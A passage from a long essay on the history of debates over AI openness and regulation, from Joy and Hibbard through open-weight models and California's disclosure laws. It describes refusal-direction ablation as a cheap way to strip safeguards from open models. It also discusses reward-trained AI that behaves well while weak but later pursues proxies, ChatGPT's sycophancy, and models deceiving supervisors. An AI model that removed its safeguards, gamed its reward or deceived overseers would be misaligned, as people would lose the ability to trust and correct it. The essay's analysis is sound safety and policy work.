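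Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, answered that Schneier's exponent also applies to secrets, so the powerful gain the most from secrecy too. He asked who would decide which people were powerful enough to be exposed, since the powerful would probably write that rule themselves. He proposed setting powerful groups against each other, as when regulators investigate companies, and letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations.

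Both men wanted citizens to record the police. They would have more to disagree about over publishing the design of a powerful machine, because everyone could read it but whoever owned the most factories or computers could do the most with it. The public can, however, use a published accident report against the organisation that had the accident.

### Joy's call to give up research

Kantrowitz had named AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as fields whose military uses might one day matter as much as nuclear weapons. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up some of this research in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried most about products that could copy themselves, such as engineered germs or robots, because they could spread, while a bomb explodes only once. He also expected that knowledge alone would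 soon allow a small group to cause a catastrophe, whereas atomic bombs had required rare materials and protected information.

Joy did not trust defences to solve the problem. Eric Drexler, the founder of the Foresight Institute, had suggested protecting the natural world with an immune system made of tiny machines. Joy objected that it might attack what it was supposed to protect.

Joy's alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to check buildings and computer networks, at companies as well as government laboratories. Joy recognised that verification becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. He also expected companies to resist revealing trade secrets, so he suggested new legal protection for their inventions. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct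 like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them.

Joy called the American renunciation of biological weapons a "shining example". The United States kept its promise, but the Soviet Union broke the treaty that followed. Nixon had also given up weapons that many of his officials thought the country did not need, whereas Joy was asking countries to give up research that they expected to cure diseases and make them rich.

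Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but thought Joy wanted to give up far too much. He argued that engineers in many industries were making things smaller for many different reasons, so a government could not close nanotechnology down like a single project. If governments banned whole fields, he expected cancer patients to lose possible treatments and the work to continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

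Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's proposal that engineers not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another proposal would make each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that it could not multiply without permission. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defences specific to each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance.

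A narrow ban requires giving up less than a broad one, but it can be harder to enforce. An inspector can easily see that a laboratory works on nanotechnology, but finding out whether one of its devices could copy itself outdoors would take much closer inspection, and probably access to the designs.

Kurzweil was somewhat reassured by computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. He expected a much stronger response to anything that could kill many people. The response to COVID-19 was enormous, but vaccines reach people far more slowly than software repairs reach computers. By 2005, he and Joy agreed that at least one piece of knowledge, the 1918 influenza genome, was too dangerous to publish, and they jointly condemned its publication.

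### Hibbard against the Singularity Institute

In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tried to draft a law for AI, which neither Joy nor Kurzweil had done. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that wanted to design AI that would remain friendly to people. Both men used "the singularity" to mean a future time when machine intelligence would rapidly grow far beyond the human level.

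The institute had written that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". It also thought them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI safe. On 9 May Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this a fundamental error. He argued that researchers might have the ideas, but companies and governments would own the biggest computers and decide what the machines were for. Companies would want profit, and governments political and military power. Only a strong public movement could make them serve everyone, and it would need a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. Hibbard compared this oversight to the regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution.

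He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "valid" undefined, so a wealthy organisation could interpret them however it liked.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day, and later messages kept the same title. He thought few people wanted to destroy the world and the real danger was someone doing it by accident. He considered it pointless to argue over whose values an AI should have while nobody knew how to give it any values reliably, and he thought anyone who could do that could also choose values fair to the whole species. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that enough computing power might let people build an AI without understanding it.

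Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he believed Hibbard was making:

- AI is a powerful tool that serves its users' short-term goals.
- Its power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same methods.
- It improves gradually across society, with no single AI racing ahead by improving itself.
- Giving an AI whatever morality you choose is easy.
- Government employees can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
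- Officials can identify the choices on which the public's interests differ from the builders', and those conflicts matter more than the builders' greater competence.

He rejected all six. He could imagine rules so simple that someone who did not understand intelligence could follow them safely, but he could not write them, and they might not exist. He also saw no chance of forcing a developer who opposed friendly AI to build it.

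Hibbard answered on 11 May that he had never called the problem easy or confined it to short-term goals. He argued that important algorithms had always been impossible to keep secret for long, so powerful organisations would get them, and that government employees already judged the safety of nuclear power stations, which were also complicated. He conceded that regulation might fail, but thought that AI would certainly be unsafe without it.

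### How fast AI would advance

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, joined the discussion on 23 May and suggested that the two sides were imagining different futures. In a "hard takeoff", one AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody outside the project has time to respond. In a "soft takeoff", AI approaches human ability gradually, which leaves time for regulation and outside review. Hibbard's proposals suited a soft takeoff, and the institute's a hard one. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

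Hibbard largely accepted this on 26 May. He wrote that there was no point in worrying about regulation if the singularity came before governments could act. But he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, partly because even a very intelligent machine would need much experience to become wise. He expected the public to notice the machines in that time and politicians to respond. He thought the kind of ban Joy wanted was impossible, and that regulating before a breakthrough would do more harm than good.

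He also answered the objection that rules would slow down honest projects and let a secret one win. He argued that a secret project would have to hide its computers and staff, while the government could spend enormous sums on a safe one. He called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem" and offered mostly hope in response, expecting dictatorships to keep disappearing and democracies to cooperate more.

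Since then, events have been closer to Hibbard's forecast than to a hard takeoff. The public has used conversational AI for years, and legislatures have had time to pass laws about it. But Yudkowsky was worried about what happens once AI can rapidly improve itself, and change may still be sudden after that point even if AI reaches it gradually.

### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard replied on 29 May with a draft, after admitting that he had no experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

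The draft applied to any machine that could learn and perform at least 10^15 mathematical operations per second. He guessed that this threshold, which he called *N*, would allow ordinary applications but exclude intelligence much greater than a human's. A machine counted as learning if its responses to inputs changed over time. Most weather models would be exempt because they did not learn, and harmless learning systems could apply for an exemption and accept inspections.

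Every machine covered by the rule would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts on human behaviour would first train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The more powerful machine would then learn to increase the happiness that the program recognised. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project, which could include several competing designs, would be allowed to build such machines. The less strict version would also license private projects. Government inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were following the rule. In both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

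He would have used the chips to find illegal projects. Because few companies could make chips, governments could require them to build in a control. Any chip faster than *N*/*M*, where *M* was 1,000 or 10,000, would detect when it was part of a large group working closely on one problem. It would then stop unless it had an inspection certificate. The idea resembled a scheme for building copy protection into chips, which Hibbard opposed. Alternatively, governments could ban open sales of the fastest chips and allow them only in inspected computing centres. The police could also recruit informers, because an ambitious project needs many people, and some of them will quarrel or take bribes.

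Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the threshold, and international bodies modelled on the IAEA would coordinate inspections. The controls would only have to last until the singularity, after which Hibbard hoped that safe AIs would take over the job. He warned that surprises could upset the plan. Someone might build a machine with human-level intelligence using only 10^11 operations per second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers.

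Yudkowsky attacked the required goal the same day. He argued that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could give everybody "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or replace people with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it became powerful enough to do either. He added that if he were in the habit of proposing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. He also wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

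Hibbard replied on 30 May that a truly intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy over a lifetime, such as families, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that a baby at first loves its mother for warmth and milk, but later understands her as a person. He enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He argued that banning machines that learn from rewards would make AI safe only by eliminating intelligence.

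### The threshold today

In 2003 a threshold of 10^15 operations per second seemed very high. Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest computer, could perform about 4 × 10^13, so it would have taken about 25 of them to reach Hibbard's limit. He expected the first intelligent machine to appear in a facility like the one that housed the Earth Simulator.

Today a single AI accelerator, a chip designed for the calculations that AI needs, can exceed it. NVIDIA, the leading maker, gives combined figures for a 100-megawatt computing centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. At the lowest precision the total is 2 × 10^21 operations per second, so each chip performs

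2 × 10^21 ÷ 40,000 = 5 × 10^16.

That is 50 times Hibbard's threshold. But the answer depends on how precisely the chip represents each number, as the company's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* show.

| Precision of each number | Operations per second, one chip | Share of Hibbard's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, running a trained model | 5 × 10^16 | 50 times |
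| 16 bits | 4 × 10^15 | 4 times |
| 32 bits | 1.3 × 10^14 | about one eighth |
| 64 bits | 3.3 × 10^13 | about one thirtieth |

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI can use much less precise ones. Hibbard wrote only "mathematical operations", so a company's lawyers could argue that one Rubin chip is far above the limit or far below it. Even on the most lenient reading, 31 chips would exceed the limit, fewer than half of the 72 in one of NVIDIA's racks.

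His lower limit for individual chips has dated even more. *N*/*M* is between 10^11 and 10^12. He thought 10^12 would be plenty for a home computer, but many phones can now exceed that.

Hibbard could have fixed these problems by defining an operation and letting regulators raise the number. The choice to measure speed would have been harder to fix, because a machine just below the limit can do the same training as a faster one by running for longer. This is one reason recent AI laws count the total computation used in training. The definition of learning also fits today's AI badly. A language model changes during training, but its parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so a company could argue that the finished product no longer learns.

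Other parts of the draft have held up better. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a 100-megawatt computing centre is hard to hide. A lock inside the chip would have to resist owners with plenty of money and time to defeat it, and it would sometimes stop harmless work such as weather forecasting, which also needs many processors working closely together. These problems are a reason to test the lock and issue certificates promptly, but they do not prove that it cannot work. In 2023 Yudkowsky himself called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI.

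### A goal that inspectors could check

The required goal was a more serious weakness. Hibbard's draft specified a training process instead of defining happiness in words, so whoever chose the experts and the examples would decide what counted as happiness for everyone. A court could check whether a company had used the approved examples, but not whether the machine had learned the intended lesson from them.

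Yudkowsky (2006) argued in *Re: Two draft papers* that early good behaviour would not show that a machine is safe. While the machine is weak, it can get its reward only by pleasing real people, so its trainers see what they hoped for. They never correct it for filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, because it cannot do that yet. Once it can, the reward from those faces outweighs any number of frowning trainers. Greater intelligence does not help, since the machine uses it to pursue whatever it has actually learned to value.

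An inspector would have the same difficulty. If a machine passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations of the same kind. The inspector would still know very little about situations that nobody could include in the tests, such as one where the machine has the power to replace its trainers.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was confusing the general framework of learning from rewards with one particular algorithm. Yudkowsky had already asked which algorithm would avoid the problem, and Hibbard had not produced one. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky again criticised Hibbard's 2001 proposal to give machines "unconditional love for all humans".

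Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded part of the argument in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, writing that an AI rewarded for human satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the prediction about smiling faces, but his example is close to the happiness drug that Yudkowsky had described in 2003. A milder version of this problem has since occurred in ChatGPT, which became excessively flattering after an update, partly because OpenAI had given users' approval more weight in training. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025.

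The draft met Yudkowsky's demand for detail, but its central requirement could have made AI more dangerous. The licensing system did not depend on that requirement. If designers had to prove that their machines were safe and nobody knew how, inspectors could have refused every licence. Hibbard's less strict option would then have become a ban, at least until someone found a way to prove safety.

Yudkowsky had no better answer on enforcement. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), Hibbard asked how the institute would get other organisations to use its safe design if it did not want government regulation, and whether it intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. Relying on the best researchers to get there first is not much of a safeguard when other people have bigger computers. Hibbard held to this point after he changed his technical ideas.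 In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he said that any summary of human values a person could write down would be inaccurate, but that the political problem worried him more than the technical one.

### From inspectors to open source

By 2008 Hibbard also wanted AI designs to be open source, meaning that anyone could read and use them. *Open Source AI* argued that the people who design and pay for very intelligent machines act on behalf of all humanity, whether they realise it or not. It added that people who act for others are always tempted to serve themselves, and that the normal way to control them is to make their decisions public.

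Publication would also let more people look for errors. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, so he thought the best alternative was to have many intelligent people examine the design. Even a proof would need public checking, because mathematicians make mistakes. This resembled Kantrowitz's argument about cherished errors, though Heartbleed later showed that people do not always examine code that is open to them. Hibbard also hoped that openness would make the politics less hostile. He had published software for displaying scientific data since 1989 and found its users unexpectedly generous, but he acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal.

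He recognised that malicious or incompetent people could use an open design. He answered that well-meaning people would build better AIs first and use them to stop the bad ones. Democratic governments had more resources than anyone else, and he again expected slow progress to give them time.

Hibbard thought nuclear and biological weapons were poor comparisons for AI. A ruling group that uses such weapons destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, so it has reason not to use them. A group that keeps a powerful AI to itself can use it every day to become richer and stronger, and perhaps to prevent anyone else from building one. This is a good reason to worry about secret AI, but publishing the design may not help much. By Schneier's reasoning, the group with the most computers would gain the most from an open design. Once anyone could copy the design, Hibbard's 2003 safeguards would depend almost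 entirely on controlling the chips.

Hibbard (2014) made a narrower demand for openness in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed testing an AI in a simulated world and letting people examine the results only after the simulation had ended, so that the AI could not bargain with them. He wanted the results to be public because the testers might still be tempted to use a powerful AI for themselves.

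Nine years later, Hibbard went much further in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), an article that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* had rejected. He demanded total transparency from any AI that communicates with the public over the internet. Its developers would have to publish their source code, design documents and training procedures, along with the goals and instructions that its owners gave it. Countries would block any system that did not comply. Each country could keep such a system away from most people on its territory, as China already does with content it dislikes, even though no country could control the whole internet. If the democracies acted together, companies elsewhere would have a strong reason to comply.

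Hibbard feared above all that advertising companies would use AI to manipulate people one by one and eventually control society. He rejected confidential audits because companies often capture their regulators, and he thought the stakes were too high to trust any small group. He answered the objection that publication would help criminals by arguing that criminals who wanted to reach the public would have to publish too, so the police could see what they were doing.

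That reply works only for criminals who need to reach the public with an AI that others can recognise. Someone who privately uses an AI to design a pathogen or find software flaws would have nothing to publish under Hibbard's rule. A propagandist could have an AI write messages and post them from ordinary accounts. Hibbard's demand makes most sense for an AI's instructions. If a company told its chatbot to steer lonely users towards expensive purchases, publishing that instruction would help the users and be of little use to a criminal. The source code and training procedures would be much more useful to someone who wanted to build another system.

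## 2015 to 2026: open AI research and downloadable models

Hibbard's idea of open AI gained much richer supporters in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everything it developed would be available to everyone, not just to a company like Google. Levy asked whether this would help "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, so if many people had AIs, they would together contain the occasional bad actor. He said nothing could stop a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

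### The most careless team sets the pace

Days later the blogger Scott Alexander quoted that interview in *Should AI Be Open?* and argued that the founders should worry instead about Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. He imagined Dr. Amoral racing Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as safety requires. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The usual hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and build up a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing. The lead disappears, and the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI advances.

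Alexander's argument assumes a hard takeoff and an AI that is difficult to control. He agreed that OpenAI's plan would make sense if progress were slow and control easy, but he thought the danger it addressed was smaller. A government could break up a company that monopolised AI, and even a world run by Google seemed to him a lesser disaster than extinction.

OpenAI's founders privately accepted part of this. Someone sent Musk the post, and in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the laboratory's research, wrote to Musk and Altman that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they came closer to building AI. He explained that everyone should benefit from the result, but the laboratory did not have to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it.

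Hibbard replied publicly to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and to use them efficiently enough to leave little room for a sudden jump. It would also need much experience of the world, as he had argued in 2003, and that would be hard to gain in secret. Dr. Amoral might copy an open design but would still need an enormous computer, which governments could find and shut down if voters insisted. Hibbard also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good, citing Volkswagen, which could misdescribe its emissions software because the code was a trade secret.

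He was right about the cost of building such systems, since only large companies and governments can afford to train the most capable models. But Hibbard and Alexander were discussing the publication of designs. Once a developer publishes a finished model, anyone with a copy pays only to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best systems from a year or less earlier. A government looking for huge computers would not find people running those models.

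### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices. A developer can publish its science, source code or data. It can also reveal its safety techniques, what its systems can do, or its goals and how it governs itself.

In the near term, he expected almost any kind of openness to do good by spreading useful technology, but he worried about the last stage of a race to build AI far more intelligent than people. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more teams will be close to the front. A leading team that needs six months after finishing its AI to build and test the controls can take that time if it is a year ahead. If it is only two months ahead, it has to skip the work or let a less careful team overtake it. A safety measure that makes the AI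 slower creates the same dilemma.

Openness also makes it less likely that one small group ends up with all the power, which was OpenAI's reason for wanting it. Bostrom found this attractive but saw complications. When algorithms are free, computing power matters more, so influence goes to people who are already rich or powerful. If a single insight is missing, open research might let a tiny group supply it and overtake everyone. Many AIs might not keep one another in check, especially if their builders had all copied the same flawed design. And if some future weapon allowed no defence, many independent powers might fail to agree on how to control it.

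Bostrom found the strongest case for openness about safety techniques. A team constantly finds out what its AI cannot do, but it can deceive itself about safety for much longer, so safety work gains more from outside criticism. He also welcomed openness about goals, because it favours projects whose aims many people share, and because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. He was less sure about openness about capabilities, because disclosing them helps governments and the public prepare but may also make competitors hurry.

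A laboratory could avoid some of the drawbacks of openness by publishing freely while advanced AI was far away and stopping later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But as Bostrom pointed out, openness that a laboratory can end at any time is not a credible promise to share the final result.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue almost any opening sentence with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse, so the company at first published only a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

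| Month in 2019 | Largest version public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | small | 124 million |
| May | medium | 355 million |
| August | large | 774 million |
| November | full | 1.5 billion |

Between stages, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to larger versions and watched for misuse. Researchers at Cornell University found that people often judged the model's articles credible, and a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make it produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

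Many researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The lack of visible misuse is consistent with their view, but also with the delay having helped. The delay could not have lasted much longer in any case, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

From 2020 OpenAI let customers use its next model, GPT-3, over the internet but kept the model on its own computers, which protected its income as well as the public. In 2023 it refused to say how large GPT-4 was, citing competition and safety, and Sutskever told a reporter that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. It did not release the weights of another large language model until August 2025.

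### What people get when they download a model

By then other companies had made downloadable models common, starting with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that anyone with the skill and the computers can run an open-weight model privately and train it further on their own data. This costs far less than building a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that users need not send their data to anyone and that the model's maker cannot alter or withdraw it.

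A company can release weights without being very transparent. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models whose training data and code are released along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data that the accepted definition of open source requires. Outsiders also can't learn what a model does by reading its weights, so they have to run tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a customer who tried it only in English could easily have missed the censorship.

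Researchers can study a model more deeply if they have its weights than if they can only ask it questions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how thirteen open-weight chat models refuse requests. In each model, refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this through a chat window. The work advanced the understanding of safeguards but also provided a cheap way to remove them.

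The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers and repair a safeguard that fails. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training, and nobody can recall the copies.

Some developers hardly try to make their models refuse dangerous requests. SaferAI, a non-profit, found in tests that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the same model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models.

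### The case for open weights

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted that people would misuse open models. CSET quotes him as saying it would be considerably more dangerous for a few companies to control the AI through which everyone gets their information. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, accused some large companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments would require their open competitors to get licences.

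Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared an AI model to a computer or a pen, which manufacturers cannot prevent people from misusing. He argued that a licensing system could therefore make a model safe only by keeping it from the public and offering a restricted service instead. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else, perhaps more than any state. Others would try to get the model by theft, bribery or blackmail, and the least scrupulous would succeed. He preferred to let everyone have the models, because he expected most people to use them to create and protect. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

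Howard's warning about concentrated power remains sound, and it applies to governments that control access as much as to companies. His remedy of regulating use works for a hospital or a bank, which regulators can find and penalize, but it does much less to stop an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model. Howard expected society to protect itself by strengthening likely targets, such as machines that print DNA. That is sensible, but many of these machines are already in use without screening, and an attacker could use one before its owner adds it.

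Some benefits of openness don't depend on releasing the most powerful models. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone with no signal, and small models can do both jobs. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which CSET quotes on the other side of the debate, accepted that publishing software had usually done more good than harm. It objected only to releasing some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future.

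### Harm compared with what?

In 2024 *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a way to test these disagreements. It asked researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. This means specifying the threat, assessing how much of it already exists and how well current defences handle it, and then showing what the model adds and how hard that would be to defend against.

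Much of the early evidence did not show how much a model added to what people could already find on the internet. In 2023 a group that included Kevin Esvelt gave volunteers an open-weight model without its safeguards and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Some got nearly all the key information, but the experiment had no comparison group using the internet alone. RAND published a study with such a comparison in January 2024. Teams with a language model produced attack plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them.

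RAND's result applies only to the models of the time, and testing for added harm becomes less reliable as models improve because each release raises the baseline for the next. If a government permitted any release that added no more than 5% to the harm already possible, ten releases could each pass and together raise possible harm to 1.05^10, or about 1.63 times the original level. A regulator would need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the last release. The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level also matters far more than the fifth, because by then attackers can already download models with similar capabilities.

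### How far behind open models are

If closed models have the same abilities but better safeguards, the marginal risk of an open release depends partly on how long those abilities have been available only in closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

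Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The gap has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

Open models seem to do worse on tests their makers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the gap on hacking tasks at six to seven months in October. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

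NIST found that Kimi K3, released in July, failed in all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models succeeded about 20 times. But on 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor matched a closed Anthropic model from June in three simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

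All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap is probably longer. Even so, if the leader paused for six months, as in Bostrom's example, developers of open-weight models would have time to catch up unless the leader had a much better unreleased model. It is harder to say how much of the small gap is due to openness, since talented staff and large computers also help developers keep up.

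### What attackers have done so far

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do.

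A large enough fall in the cost of an attack is itself a marginal risk, even if, as supporters of open models can fairly say, the agency found nothing new and criminals were misusing closed models too. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but $850 would buy 714 attempts with it and only ten with Opus. If each attempt succeeded 10% of the time with Opus and 0.5% of the time with DeepSeek, the chance of at least one success for that money would be 65% with Opus and 97% with DeepSeek. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model often gets stuck at the same step, but an attacker can also try thousands of different targets.

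Firefox's developers work in public, so a repair can appear in the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Previously, this took scarce expertise. Withholding the model's weights would not have removed the problem, because the repairs would still have been public. Browser makers can give attackers less time by delivering updates sooner after the code appears.

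Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long defended open models, treated the autumn as a test of the warnings. In April Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 reached the same level in August, and wrote some weeks later that little had happened and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked. PHP2Shell and a series of other serious flaws followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, though he thought it suited people who, like him, had always expected difficulties. He expected an expensive, turbulent period in which the industry changes how it handles software.

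PHP2Shell is weak evidence against open models, because defenders found those flaws, some in an audit that OpenAI sponsored. The attacks that the British agency described are stronger evidence. So far, they fit Lambert's expectation of faster and more frequent attacks better than the predictions of disaster.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there was little point in debating access to one closed model when freely available ones were catching up. But a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. The gap that AISI measured is more than long enough for the repairs that PHP's volunteers took ten weeks to prepare, but too short for replacing a water company's encryption.

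## 2024 to 2026: laws that make AI developers disclose

Outsiders usually have to trust a developer's claim that it monitors its closed models for misuse and would withdraw any that proved dangerous. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, tried to change this in California, where most leading American AI companies are based.

His bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists its requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against hackers and a way to fully shut the system down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new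 state board would have updated the rules. If a model did serious harm, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $50 million.

OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill applied the same strict standards whether or not anyone used a model for something risky. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence and asked a group of experts to propose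 some.

### Trust but verify

Lawmakers faced what specialists call an evidence dilemma. If they regulated early, they might lock in bad rules, but if they waited for proof of danger, they might act too late. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the governor's group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended making companies produce the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and officials get ways to check it.

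The report cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because it concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI companies likewise know far more than anyone else about their models, and the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have that knowledge too. It suggested requiring developers to report accidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also wanted oversight of models that companies use only internally, because a capable model might learn to deceive the people supervising it.

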